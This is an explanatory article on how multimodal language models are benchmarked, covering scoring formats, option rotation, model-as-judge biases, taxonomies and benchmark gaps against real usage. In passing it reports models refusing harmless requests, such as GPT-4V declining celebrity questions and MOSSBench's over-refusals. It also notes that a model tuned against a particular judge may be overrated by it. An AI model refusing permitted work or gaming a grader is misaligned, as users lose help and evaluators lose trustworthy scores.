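# Evaluating multimodal language models: perception, compositional reasoning, alignment and trustworthiness

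## What a multimodal model is and how its answers are scored

A multimodal language model accepts images, and often video or sound, alongside text, and replies in text. People use such models to read charts and scanned documents, describe photographs and answer questions about what a camera shows. To evaluate one, a tester gives it inputs with known correct answers and scores its replies. The scoring method can change a model's result by 20 or 30 percentage points, which is often more than the gap between two competing models.

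A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. An item is one question with its image (or other input) and its correct answer. A metric is the formula used to calculate a reported figure from the scored items. The most common metric is accuracy, the percentage of items the model gets right. The chance level is the score expected from random answering. An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance on yes/no questions, but it is twice the chance level of 25% on questions with four options.

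### From image to reply

Most multimodal models have three parts, which *MME-Survey* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *A Survey on Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang and Zhang, 2024) describe similarly. An encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers that represent its regions. A projector converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then receives these converted pieces, called visual tokens, along with the question, and writes its reply one token at a time. Sound and other inputs usually have their own encoders. In the Qwen3-VL models (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), the projector is a small two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token. If the encoder or the merging step loses a detail, the language model cannot recover it, though it can still guess from the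 wording of the question.

Some newer models don't use an encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that replaces a 550-million-parameter encoder with a single 35-million-parameter matrix, which projects patches of raw pixels directly into the language model. The other sizes in the family keep their encoders. Scoring works the same way for both designs because it uses only the input and the reply.

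Training usually has three stages. First, the model learns to predict image captions, which ties the visual tokens to words. Developers often train only the projector in this stage and freeze the encoder and the language model. Second, instruction tuning trains the model on examples that each combine an instruction, an input and a good response. Third, in preference tuning, people or another model mark which of two responses is better, and training makes responses like the better one more likely. Two common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model on rewards based on people's judgments, and direct preference optimization, which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model.

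Two of these stages affect scoring directly. Instruction tuning largely determines whether a model can keep to a format such as "answer with one letter". The last stage may already involve an automatic grader. For example, Qwen Team combined rewards from fixed rules with scores from other Qwen models acting as judges. A model that has learned to give answers that a particular judge favors may get higher scores from that judge than it should, so an evaluator should use a different one.

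### One question in four formats

One item in the MMBench benchmark pairs a picture of apples with the question of how many there are. The correct answer is four. The same picture can be used in each of the common formats.

| Format | Item | From reply to score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | "Are there four apples in the image?" | A script looks for "yes" or "no" | 50% |
| Multiple choice | "How many apples are there?", with the options 4, 3, 2 and 1 | A script or a language model extracts the chosen letter | 25% |
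| Short answer | The same question without options | A script compares the reply with "4" | Low, though small counts are easy to guess |
| Free text | "Describe the fruit in the image." | A person or another model grades the reply, for instance from 0 to 5 | None fixed |

Short answers are hard to guess, but scoring them produces false negatives. A script that requires an exact match will reject "There are four apples" when the answer key has "4". *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "bicycle" when the key has "bike".

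False negatives were one reason researchers moved away from single-task tests in 2023. VQA v2, a collection of 453,000 question–answer pairs with answers of about one word, had long been a standard measure, but it gave one figure for one task, so developers learned little about which abilities their model lacked. The new models could also do things that such datasets never tested, such as working out the output of code in a photograph. And because every developer now assembled its own training data, nobody could be sure that the data didn't include a public test set. Researchers responded with suites, which are benchmarks with newly written questions on many abilities. MME appeared in June 2023 with 14 subtasks and MMBench in July with 20 abilities. Both are now nearly obsolete as measures of progress, though their scoring rules have held up better than their questions. GPT-4V, one of the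 best models of its day, scored 74.3% on the revised MMBench of 2024, and Qwen Team reported about 89% in 2025.

### Yes/no questions in pairs

A model that says "yes" to everything gets half of a balanced yes/no test right. *MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by using two questions for every image, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". It reports accuracy over questions and a stricter measure, accuracy+, which is the share of images for which the model gets both questions right. Random answering gives 50% accuracy and 25% accuracy+.

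The counting subtask has 30 images with two questions each. A model that always answers "yes" gets 30 of the 60 questions right but never gets both questions right for the same image, so its accuracy is 50% and its accuracy+ is 0%. mPLUG-Owl had exactly these scores on both counting and position. BLIP-2, a somewhat better model, got 45 of the 60 counting questions right (75%) but got both questions right for only 18 of the 30 images (60%). For another nine images it got only one of the two questions right, which is weak evidence that it could count.

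MME adds the percentages for accuracy and accuracy+, so each subtask has a maximum score of 200 points, and random guessing scores 75 on average. In a subtask with 30 images, a single image changes accuracy+ by 3.3 points, so small differences between models on one subtask mean little.

Pairing questions does not help when a model declines to answer. GPT-4V scored 0% on both measures for recognizing celebrities, where random guessing would average 50% and 25%. Refusal is the likely cause, since Liu and colleagues found that 74% of the questions GPT-4V rejected on MMBench concerned celebrities. When a score is far below chance, it is usually worth reading the replies before drawing conclusions about the model's ability.

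### Multiple choice under rotation

Random guessing among four options scores about 25%, and many models also favour a particular letter or position. Liu and colleagues introduced circular evaluation to address both problems. The tester asks the question once per option, shifting the options by one place each time, and counts the item as correct only if the model is right every time. In their example with the apples, the correct answer appears at A, D, C and B in turn. The model picks A, D, B and B, so it gets three of the four passes right but scores nothing for the item.

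Rotation removes most of the points a model gains by guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option items and guesses blindly on the other 40. In a single pass, its expected score is 60 + 40 × 1/4 = 70 points. Under rotation, it must guess an item correctly four times in a row to get the point, a 1 in 256 chance, so its expected score falls to 60.2. A weaker model that knows 20 items would expect 40 points in a single pass and 20.3 under rotation. The gap between the two models therefore grows from 30 points to about 40, close to the 40-item difference in what they know.

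The drops were often larger than guessing can explain. With rotation, OpenFlamingo v2 fell from 36.7% to 2.6%, and GPT-4V fell from 85.1% to 74.3%. If guessing alone had inflated GPT-4V's first score, it would have answered about 80 items in 100 correctly without guessing (80 + 20 × 1/4 = 85) and scored near 80% with rotation. The remaining six points or so presumably come from answers that changed with the order of the options. This estimate is rough because some MMBench items have only two or three options and a single refusal also fails an item.

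Recent models still change their answers when the options are reordered. Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, tested seven multimodal models and found that reversing the list of options changed 30–45% of answers on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, and 3.5–36% on the other datasets. This position bias appears to grow with difficulty. In a test on bird photographs, *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that LLaVA-v1.5-13B spread its choices evenly on easy items, but on hard ones chose "A" nearly three times as often as "A" was correct. Position bias therefore distorts scores most on the hard benchmarks used to compare the best models.

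Counting how often a model picks each letter can miss sensitivity to answer order, because leans in different directions can cancel out. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) therefore measures separately how often answers change with the order and in which direction the changing answers lean. Two common remedies, combining the answers from several orderings and applying a statistical correction, each roughly halved a pooled bias score. The first also reduced the number of questions with unstable answers by about a third, while the second barely reduced it.

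Circular evaluation needs up to four times as many model calls, although the tester can stop at the first wrong answer. It also scores one wrong answer in four passes the same as four wrong answers, so scores on hard material can be too low to compare models. In *CHOICE* (2024), a benchmark of satellite and aerial images, accuracy on several tasks fell to zero or close to it. It seems best to report the single-pass score as well, because the difference between the two scores is informative.

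### When the script cannot read the answer

Many models answer multiple-choice questions with a sentence instead of an option letter. Liu and colleagues found that a simple script could identify a choice in only 64.8% of VisualGLM-6B's replies. When they used GPT-4 to match the remaining replies to the options, VisualGLM-6B's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 63.1% on the same replies. GPT-4V's accuracy rose by 3.6 points. On a sample of about 420 hard replies, GPT-4 extracted the same choice as human volunteers in 91.5% of cases.

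*MME-Industry* (2025) instead treats the complete reply as the answer, so a correct letter followed by an explanation counts as wrong. Its reason is that following instructions is part of the ability being tested. This policy is defensible for a product that passes the reply to other software, but it mixes instruction following with visual perception. A model can be much better at one than the other. OpenFlamingo v2 followed the required format almost perfectly but was among the worst models on MMBench. Evaluators can avoid mixing the two abilities by reporting the share of unreadable replies separately.

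### People and models as graders

Free-text answers need a grader who can recognize a right answer in any wording. People can do this, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree. Shih, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks*, had three people and one model grade replies to 280 items from 0 (totally wrong or empty) to 5 (correct, with a sound justification). On the image items, the three people gave the model Qwen-2.5 average scores of 2.52, 3.28 and 2.28, a spread of one point. For an item about a chart with four labelled epochs, Gemini-2.5 named all four and got a 5. Phi-4 gave the right number of epochs but invented their names and got a 3, though a script that checked only the number would have given it full marks.

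The model judge in this study, Gemini-3-pro, mostly ranked the three tested models as the people did, and Shih and colleagues conclude that it is reliable for comparisons. But it may have favoured Gemini-2.5, a model from its own family. On average, it scored Gemini-2.5 between 0.10 and 0.54 points higher than people did for text, audio, video and images. In all eight comparisons for the two outside models, its average was no more than 0.02 points above the human average. Gemini-2.5 was also the strongest model overall, however, and a judge that spreads its scores more widely than people do would produce the same pattern. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) describes the general difficulty that a judge may rate its own text higher because the text really is better.

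Judges also favour answers because of their position and length. In a study of text-only judges, *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that they favoured the first of two responses on every criterion. When people called a tie and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer response 68.7% of the time. Running each comparison in both orders exposes position bias. Length bias is harder to deal with, because longer answers often do contain more information.

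The most serious fault in a model used to judge multimodal answers is that it may hardly use the image. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better of two answers to a question about a picture, then repeated the test without the picture. Agreement with human choices fell by less than five points, and for GPT-4o on one benchmark only from 66.5% to 65.5%. The judges favoured answers that looked more informative. When the more informative answer was wrong, their accuracy was 40.6 to 59.0 points lower than when it was right. The same model often answered correctly when asked the question directly, so failure to perceive the image was not the main problem.

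In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) tested 26 judges that score single answers from 1 to 10 by replacing the image with a black one. They measured the drop in score as a share of the largest possible drop. A drop from 9 to 7, for example, gives (9 − 7)/(9 − 1) = 0.25, and a sound judge should come near 1. The average was 0.29, but the result depended heavily on the judge, with GPT-5.1 at 0.19 and Gemini-3-Pro at 0.91. When the question was replaced with an unrelated one, the average was 0.98, so the judges detected a mismatch in the text far more reliably than a missing image.

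Lee and colleagues let three judges abstain, because an answer about an image that cannot be seen arguably can't be scored fairly, but the overall results hardly changed. Instructing the judge to inspect the question, the image and the response in turn helped somewhat, raising one judge's overall reliability from 0.66 to 0.73, where 1 is ideal. Anyone who relies on a model judge can repeat the black-image test on a few dozen items with little effort, and should also have people grade a sample of the same replies.

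## How surveys and test suites divide the field

Evaluators have to decide what to test as well as how to score replies. Two surveys from 2024 cover 200 and 211 benchmarks. Most people organize this material with a taxonomy, which sorts abilities, tasks or risks into categories. No taxonomy has become standard. *MME-Survey* lists this first among the field's open problems, and newer taxonomies still differ. The choice of taxonomy determines which items evaluators average together and which abilities they forget to test.

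### Huang and Zhang's scheme

In August 2024, Huang and Zhang divided tasks into general tasks, which matter in almost any use, and specific tasks, which belong to particular fields or kinds of input. They split the general tasks into understanding and trustworthiness.

Understanding has three parts. Recognition means naming what a picture contains: concepts (objects and scenes), attributes (such as material or mood), actions and written text. Perception covers object location, object relations such as "left of", and object interaction. Reasoning means drawing conclusions from common sense, logic, or social, physical or natural relationships. Most other authors use "perception" for the first two parts together.

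The five categories of trustworthiness are robustness (steady performance on noisy or misleading inputs), hallucination (making claims about the input that it does not support), ethics, bias and safety. The specific tasks are socioeconomic (culture and society), scientific (mathematics, natural science and engineering), medical, and agent tasks (planning and taking actions, for instance in a phone app). The last group covers video, audio, 3D scans and remote sensing (satellite and aerial images).

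The scheme works well as a checklist, but its categories overlap. It treats quantity as an attribute but puts counting objects under object location. Ethics includes avoiding biased and harmful content, which bias and safety also cover. The only benchmark listed under ethics, MultiTrust, also appears under robustness, bias and safety. MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, appears in six categories, from commonsense reasoning to medical analysis, so its overall score is weak evidence about any one of them.

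### Five other schemes

*A Survey on Benchmarks of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024) sorts 200 benchmarks into five groups, while *A Survey on Multimodal Benchmarks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorts 211 into four. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) arranges tests in four historical levels, from the image-labeling contests of the early 2010s to tests of planning and creativity. The newest of these schemes, in *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (Chervyakov, Isaeva and colleagues, 2025), merges the skill lists of earlier benchmarks into a taxonomy for MERA Multi, a test suite with 18 tasks in Russian.

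| Scheme | Top-level groups | Place of trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Zhang | Understanding; trustworthiness; specific tasks | A branch of general evaluation |
| Li, Lu and colleagues | Perception and understanding; cognition and reasoning; specific domains; key capabilities; other modalities | Key capabilities, next to conversation |
| Fu and colleagues | Foundational capability; model behavior; extended applications | Mostly model behavior |
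| Li, Chen and colleagues | Understanding; reasoning; generation; application | Generation |
| Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj | Recognition; applied logic and comprehension; expert-level integration; abstract and creative intelligence | Robustness and fairness are checks at every level |
| Chervyakov and colleagues | Knowledge; perception; reasoning | No group of its own; ethics is part of knowledge |

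The surveys use the same terms differently and put the same topics in different categories. "Understanding" includes reasoning for Huang and Zhang but not for Li, Chen and colleagues. Mathematics is a specific task in Huang and Zhang's scheme, a foundational capability in *MME-Survey*, and a form of reasoning in the other two surveys from 2024. Fu and colleagues discuss one set of robustness tests, on sketches and unusual images, under both safety and extended applications.

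Categories can also set the weights in a total score. MERA Multi has 11 image tasks, 4 audio tasks and 3 video tasks, and Chervyakov and colleagues give each type of input a third of the total. Each video task therefore counts for 1/9 and each image task for 1/33. If all 18 tasks had equal weight, a video task would count for half as much.

### The categories inside the suites

Test suites have their own taxonomies. Besides MME and MMBench, model comparisons often include SEED-Bench (2023), which has about 19,000 multiple-choice questions on images and video, and MMStar (2024), which has 1,500 questions that its developers chose because they depend on the image.

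| Suite | Structure | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| MME | Perception (10 subtasks) and cognition (4) | Existence, count, position, color, posters, celebrities, scenes, landmarks, artworks, text; commonsense reasoning, calculation, translation, code |
| MMBench | Perception (12 abilities) and reasoning (8) | Perception of the whole image, of single objects and across objects; reasoning about attributes, about relations and by logic |
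| SEED-Bench | 9 image categories and 3 video categories | Scene, identity, attributes, location, count, spatial relations, interaction, visual reasoning, text; action recognition, action prediction, procedures |
| MMStar | 6 core abilities with 18 subdivisions | Coarse perception, fine-grained perception, instance reasoning, logical reasoning, science and technology, mathematics |

Li, Chen and colleagues file MME, MMBench, MMStar and SEED-Bench under "comprehensive perception", but the suites differ a good deal in how much they test perception. Reasoning and knowledge make up 4 of 14 categories in MME, 8 of 20 in MMBench and 4 of 6 in MMStar. Only one of SEED-Bench's nine image categories is about reasoning. A model that is strong at perception but weak at reasoning will tend to rank higher on SEED-Bench than on MMStar, so overall scores should be reported with category scores.

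### Where four kinds of test end up

Four kinds of test show how far the surveys diverge.

| Kind of test | Huang and Zhang | Li, Lu and colleagues | Fu and colleagues | Li, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Trustworthiness | Key capabilities, separate from trustworthiness | Model behavior | Generation |
| Reading text in images | Recognition | Specific domains | Foundational capability | Perception; charts and documents under reasoning |
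| Spatial relations | Perception | Reasoning | No category | Perception and reasoning |
| Compositional tests | Attributes, object relations and object interaction | "Nuanced vision-language alignment", within perception | No category | Perception |

The other two schemes sort tests differently. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj place compositional tests at the second level and HallusionBench, a hallucination test, at the third. Text reading and spatial relations have no level of their own. Chervyakov and colleagues map each task to several skills. A task that requires a model to identify objects, read a sign and explain why something happened would count toward all three skills.

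Li, Chen and colleagues treat hallucination as a fault in generated text. This suits tests that collect free descriptions, but it suits POPE less well, because that hallucination test consists of yes/no questions about whether a named object is in the image. MME's existence subtask has questions of the same kind, but they count as perception. An evaluator who reports POPE under trustworthiness and MME under perception has therefore measured much the same thing twice.

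Huang and Zhang classify reading text in images as basic recognition, while Li, Lu and colleagues treat it as a specialized domain that includes documents, charts and web pages. Both views are reasonable, since reading a street sign is much simpler than finding the right total on a scanned invoice. But anyone who uses Li, Lu and colleagues' "perception and understanding" group as a complete test of vision will leave out reading.

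Whether a test suite classes spatial relations as perception or reasoning can change how a model is judged. Suppose a model scores 90% on objects and attributes, 50% on spatial relations and 70% on logic, with equally many items in each set. If spatial relations count as perception, the model averages 70% on both perception and reasoning. If they count as reasoning, it averages 90% on perception and 60% on reasoning. The same replies therefore make the model look balanced under the first scheme, but good at seeing and poor at reasoning under the second. Reporting spatial relations separately avoids the problem.

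Compositional tests check whether a model can tell apart scenes or sentences made of the same parts in different arrangements. In Winoground, a model has to match two images with two captions that contain the same words in different orders. ARO, whose captions have altered attributes, relations or word order, appears in three of Huang and Zhang's categories. EQBEN, which uses images with very small changes in meaning, appears in four. Each placement is defensible because an altered caption depends on some attribute or relation, but averaging the result with those from simpler questions hides it. A model can recognize red, blue, a car and a house, and still confuse a red car beside a blue house with a blue car beside a red house.

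None of the four surveys in the table has a category named for composition. Li, Lu and colleagues come closest, because they group Winoground, ARO, EQBEN and similar tests together. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj give composition the most prominence, listing it as one of the weaknesses that led researchers to build the second level of tests.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

Li, Lu and colleagues' label for compositional tests includes the word "alignment", which can mislead readers who know it from AI safety. The label refers to cross-modal alignment, which is how well a text matches an image, or how well a model's internal representations of the two correspond. Preference alignment is how well a model's answers match what people want from it.

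Huang and Zhang use "alignment" in both senses when they describe training. Their "alignment pre-training", on image captions, is cross-modal, while their "alignment for human preference" is preference tuning. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj call their second level "alignment" in the cross-modal sense. In *MME-Survey*, "alignment tuning" means preference tuning.

A model can do well on cross-modal alignment and badly on alignment with human preferences, or the reverse. If a user uploads a photograph of a stranger's medical letter, a model that transcribes it perfectly shows good cross-modal alignment, but most people would not want it to reveal the contents. Another model may give a friendly, well-organized description of a dog that is not in the picture. The two kinds of alignment also affect each other. Fu and colleagues note that developers use preference tuning to reduce hallucinations,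 so training on people's preferences can also improve the match between text and image.

Huang and Zhang's scheme has no category for either kind of alignment. Its ethics and safety categories cover part of preference alignment, but not whether an answer is helpful or follows the user's instructions. An evaluator who starts from this scheme should therefore add both, under separate names.

### Four ways to sort tests

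These schemes divide the field by ability, application, risk or historical difficulty, and most use more than one of these principles. Huang and Zhang, for instance, sort understanding by ability, trustworthiness by risk and most specific tasks by application.

**By ability.** Grouping tests by ability is useful because abilities carry over to untested tasks, and a failure can show developers what to repair. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) make this case for language models in general in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, arguing that a task score measures how well a model did but doesn't explain why. A model may get a reasoning question wrong because it reasoned badly or because it lost track of earlier information. Their taxonomy has 14 domains and 91 subskills in three layers, with perception, attention and memory at the bottom and abilities such as planning and moral reasoning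 at the top. The categories come from research on human cognition, which Fu and colleagues also suggested as a source for a standard taxonomy.

The main objection to these divisions is that most realistic items need several abilities at once. Fu and colleagues point out that a question about a chart may involve reading text, judging positions, reasoning and arithmetic. Fang and colleagues accept that their domains overlap, and they have not validated the links they propose between layers. A score for a whole domain may also mainly reflect one subskill. When Fang and colleagues mapped 15,934 papers on language models to their taxonomy, the most common subskill in a typical domain appeared in about 98% of that domain's papers.

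Breaking a problem into parts helps show where a model fails. We-Math, a benchmark of visual mathematics problems, has separate questions for the steps of each problem. Fu and colleagues report that most models tended to solve the whole problem from memory and could not answer the questions about its parts. So a correct final answer is poor evidence that a model has every ability the problem seems to require.

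**By application.** A buyer usually wants to know whether a model can do one job, and a test of that job shows this more directly than a profile of abilities. On OmniMedVQA, a 2024 test with images from real medical settings, the best specialized medical model, Med-VInT, scored 41.5%, while the general-purpose BLIP-2 scored 50.7%. Both models are now long out of date, but the result shows that a specialized model is not always the better choice in its own field. Fu and colleagues add that a test of an application should record cost and speed, and should include conventional software, such as dedicated text-recognition systems, for comparison. However, results may not carry over to even a closely related job.

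**By risk.** Decisions about releasing or permitting a model often depend on rare, serious failures, which an average over abilities can hide. A list of risks helps evaluators look for these failures, but they may miss any that the list omits. MultiTrust covers truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy, but Huang and Zhang have no category for privacy. They put MMUBench, which tests whether developers can make a model forget particular visual concepts, under safety. Li, Lu and colleagues connect this test with removing private information from models. Li, Chen and colleagues place it under fine-grained perception, where few readers interested in privacy would look.

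Risk evaluations also need to test for excessive refusal, because a model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on many safety tests. MOSSBench measures how often models refuse harmless requests because something in the image looks dangerous. Fu and colleagues report that such refusals were common across the 20 models tested, especially among the safer ones.

**By historical difficulty.** Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj explain each generation of tests by the weaknesses of the one before. Recognition tests such as ImageNet required only labels, so researchers moved on to questions about images. Models then learned shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer, and researchers built tests like GQA to expose them. This history is useful for deciding which tests to retire and what to build next. It also shows that later tests measure more complex skills but are more expensive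 to run and often less reliable, because scoring depends more on judgment.

The levels are a poor guide to what a particular model can do, because passing the third level doesn't guarantee that a model has mastered the first two. Fang and colleagues describe "ability inversion", in which language models can do well on advanced tasks but remain unreliable at elementary ones such as counting. The third level also no longer marks the limit of what models can do. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj noted in 2025 that models such as Gemini 3 Pro were rapidly saturating its reasoning tests, and they recommended tests that people keep updating with new, harder items.

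### A worked choice for three evaluators

Suppose a hospital wants a model to read chest X-rays and scanned referral letters and draft notes for a radiologist. The hospital should start with the application when choosing tests, but "medical" is too broad a category. GMAI-MMBench, a medical benchmark, covers 39 types of image and 18 clinical tasks, and the hospital needs only a few of these. It should use those and add its own cases.

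The hospital also needs tests from several general categories. It needs to test text reading because of the letters, and spatial relations because left and right matter. It needs a compositional test because a note can name the right findings but put them in the wrong places, such as reporting fluid in the left lung and a mass in the right when the X-ray shows the reverse. Hallucination tests should use free text, since that is what the model will write. Robustness tests should include images from different scanners, and the hospital should check privacy and compare error rates across groups of patients. It can skip remote sensing, creativity and most general knowledge.

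A developer training the next version of a general model needs scores for the whole range of abilities, at the lowest level of the taxonomy. Composition and spatial relations should be scored separately, because a change in training may improve object recognition without changing either. A few application tests can show whether gains carry over to real work. The historical view helps to identify tests that have become too easy for the model, though the developer should keep a small set of elementary items in case of ability inversion. The developer should also repeat the safety tests after each round of training, because Fu and colleagues report that the tuning methods of 2024 weakened safeguards that the underlying language models already had.

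A regulator deciding whether to allow the hospital's product would first consider safety, privacy, fairness, robustness, hallucination and needless refusals. How serious each risk is depends on the application, since an invented object matters far more in an X-ray report than in a holiday caption. General ability scores are less useful here, except for checking the developer's claims. The regulator should ask for hallucination and robustness results on chest X-rays, because results on everyday photographs may not apply to them.

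## What existing benchmarks cover and leave out

Most teams that build a benchmark use top-down design, in which they list abilities and write questions for each one. The list largely determines what a high score means. In usage-based design, a team collects real requests and takes its categories from them. The largest comparison so far between benchmarks and real use suggests that top-down benchmarks cover questions with short, fixed answers very well but rarely test the longer documents and programs that many people want from a model.

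### From categories to scores

Liu and colleagues put perception and reasoning at the top of MMBench's categories because people need both for most real-world tasks, such as recognizing objects and making decisions. They defined 20 narrower abilities, wrote 10 to 20 sample questions for each, and asked student volunteers to add more that fitted the definitions. To keep the test balanced, they aimed for roughly equal numbers of questions per ability, with at least 125 for each and 3,217 in total. Twelve of the 20 abilities belong to perception, so about three-fifths of the questions should too. If the team had divided reasoning into more abilities than perception, reasoning would have had the larger share, even if nobody had decided that it mattered more.

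Categories can also determine which model leads a ranking. MERA Multi, the Russian suite, weights images, audio and video equally. For its joint leaderboard, Chervyakov and colleagues multiply a model's average score on the tasks it attempted by the share of the benchmark it covered. A model that accepts only images and averages 90% on the 11 image tasks would cover one of three input types, so its total would be 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30. A model that averages 50% on every input type would get 0.50 and rank higher. The image model could still lead the separate image leaderboard, but a buyer who looks only at the joint one would miss that.

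Rankings may affect training. Liu and colleagues offer theirs as feedback for improving models. Fu and colleagues report that developers often respond to such scores by adding many fixed-answer questions to their instruction-tuning data, which may make the model worse at conversation. This is plausible, but they give no measurements of how common the practice is or how much harm it does.

### How researchers find gaps

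Li, Lu and colleagues describe the history of general benchmarks as a series of fixes to earlier ones. LLaVA-Bench and OwlEval were too small, so researchers built MME. OwlEval also needed human graders, so the MMBench team used GPT-4 to match answers to options. Fixed answers could not capture open conversation, so Open-VQA and TouchStone accepted free-form ones. Those tests were also small, so SEED-Bench provided six times as many annotated questions as existing benchmarks. Nearly all of these fixes concern the size or format of a test, and none began with a check of which tasks people bring to a model.

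Chervyakov and colleagues merged the skill lists of earlier benchmarks, partly to find skills that lacked tests, and designed some of their new datasets to fill those gaps. This method works well for finding categories with few tests, but if all the earlier lists omitted an activity, the merged list will probably omit it too.

In a 2024 survey, Fu and colleagues wrote that there were too few tests of instruction following, multi-turn conversation, creative writing based on images, and commercial tasks such as reading invoices. They also criticized the field for relying on fixed-answer questions about perception and reasoning, citing MME and MMBench as examples.

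This was partly self-criticism, because Fu and colleagues belong to the teams behind MME, MMBench and the LLaVA models. Those teams also built Video-MME, MME-RealWorld and two widely used evaluation toolkits, VLMEvalKit and LMMs-Eval, and the VLMEvalKit team runs a public leaderboard. Chaoyou Fu, who is first author of MME and led the survey, also co-authored Li, Lu and colleagues' survey. These researchers know the practical problems of evaluation better than most, but when the same people define categories, write tests, maintain the software and review the field, outsiders challenge their shared assumptions less. Fu and colleagues' survey presents their own MME-RealWorld as the example to follow in solving the problem of small samples.

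The evidence for the influence of taxonomies is therefore stronger at some steps than at others.

| Step | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Categories set the number of questions | Liu and colleagues describe the procedure for MMBench | Documented |
| Categories set weights in the total score | Chervyakov and colleagues give the formula for MERA Multi | Documented |
| Scores change what developers train on | Fu and colleagues report it as common practice | Reported without measurements |
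| Gaps in a category map lead to new tests | Chervyakov and colleagues used their map in this way | Documented for one suite |
| Gaps listed in surveys lead to new tests across the field | The history told by Li, Lu and colleagues is consistent with it | Inferred |

### What people ask an assistant to do with images

Ye, Counts and colleagues (2026), in *From Images to Tasks*, compared benchmarks with records of real use. They took a random sample of conversations with Microsoft's assistant Copilot from August and September 2024, excluding business and education accounts. Users had uploaded at least one image in 42,617 of these conversations.

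To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries and never saw the images. GPT-4o mini wrote two summaries of up to 50 words for each session, one of the user's goal and one of the image and the task requested. The model then went through 10,000 sessions in batches of 200, revising a list of categories as it went. It then assigned every session a main capability and, where one applied, a second.

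The list has ten capabilities: recognition, knowledge, reading text, spatial awareness, reasoning, writing text, writing code, data analysis, document processing, and creating or editing images. About 74% of sessions needed more than one. In a typical session, the model had to recognize or read something and then explain it, calculate with it, or write something based on it. One user wanted a disability claim drafted from screenshots of messages. Another wanted a fantasy cricket game written in Python, guided by pictures of the planned screens.

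Counts of single capabilities are less certain, because Ye and colleagues report two sets that do not match. Reading text appears 7,136 times in one set and 3,804 times in the other, while writing text appears 3,072 and 9,890 times. Both sets supposedly include main and second labels. If so, the lower count for writing must be wrong, because the pairing of knowledge with writing alone accounts for 3,563 sessions. Recognition ranks first and knowledge second in both sets, but the order of the rest is unclear.

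Image sessions were more varied than text-only ones. A statistical detector trained on text-only sessions flagged 76% of image sessions as unusual, while one trained on image sessions flagged 43% of text-only sessions. But many users did not strictly need the image. Two people who reviewed 200 image sessions judged, on average, that only 30% could not reasonably be completed from text alone. Ye and colleagues suggest that users often upload a screenshot of code or a table to avoid retyping it.

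The researchers repeated much of the analysis on 23,413 ChatGPT sessions from November 2024 and January 2025. The ten categories covered all but 62 of them. Creating or editing images was the most common main capability, partly because the records did not distinguish images users uploaded from images ChatGPT generated. The sample included only desktop users in the United States. It supports the list of categories but provides little evidence of how often people need each one.

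### Comparing supply with demand

Ye and colleagues then applied the ten categories to 253 benchmark papers. GPT-5.4 extracted 1,173 tasks from the papers. The researchers removed tasks without still images, along with 17 broad ones that needed five or more capabilities, which left 866. For each pair of capabilities, they calculated a supply-to-demand ratio:

supply-to-demand ratio = (share of benchmark tasks that need the pair) ÷ (share of user sessions that need the pair)

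A ratio of 1 means the pair is as common in benchmarks as in use. Ye and colleagues call coverage strong at 1 or above, limited from 0.3 up to 1, and incidental below 0.3.

Recognition with reasoning is the best-covered of the common pairs. It appears in 218 of the 866 benchmark tasks (25.2%) and 3,437 of the 42,617 user sessions (8.1%), so its share of tasks is 3.12 times its share of sessions. Typical items involve counting objects or answering a question about a scientific figure.

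Knowledge with writing is the most common pair in real use, appearing in 3,563 of 42,617 sessions (8.4%), but only 16 of 866 benchmark tasks (1.8%) require it. Its share of benchmark tasks is 0.22 times its share of sessions. For the shares to match, about 72 of the 866 tasks would have to require it.

| Pair of capabilities | Share of sessions | Benchmark tasks (of 866) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
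| Knowledge + writing text | 8.4% | 16 | 0.22 |
| Recognition + reasoning | 8.1% | 218 | 3.12 |
| Knowledge + recognition | 7.8% | 85 | 1.26 |
| Recognition + writing text | 5.4% | 89 | 1.91 |
| Knowledge + reasoning | 5.0% | 83 | 1.92 |
| Writing code + recognition | 3.9% | 3 | 0.09 |
| Data analysis + recognition | 2.7% | 9 | 0.39 |
| Reading text + recognition | 2.3% | 40 | 2.00 |
| Reading text + writing text | 2.1% | 8 | 0.43 |
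| Writing code + reasoning | 2.0% | 2 | 0.11 |

The five pairs with ratios below 1 all involve writing, code or data analysis. Benchmark tasks that combine knowledge with writing usually require only a short explanation, such as why a financial trend occurred, while users wanted complete research summaries, policies and reports. Chart benchmarks test whether a model can read off values, but users also wanted it to calculate, compare and recommend what to do.

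The gap is widest for code. The few matching tasks involve reading code, lightly editing it, or reproducing a plot, whereas users wanted models to build working interfaces from mockups and write algorithms for photographed problems. The count of two tasks for code with reasoning overstates the coverage, because one of them, the code subtask in MME, requires only yes-or-no answers and no code.

Ye and colleagues recommend tests that follow a whole job from the image to the finished product. Graders would check whether the product is faithful to the image, whether any code runs, and whether the result helps with the decision at hand. Checking whether code runs is fairly easy to automate. Judging a long report is much harder, and the model judges Zou and colleagues tested would be a poor choice because they barely use the image.

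### How far to trust the ratios

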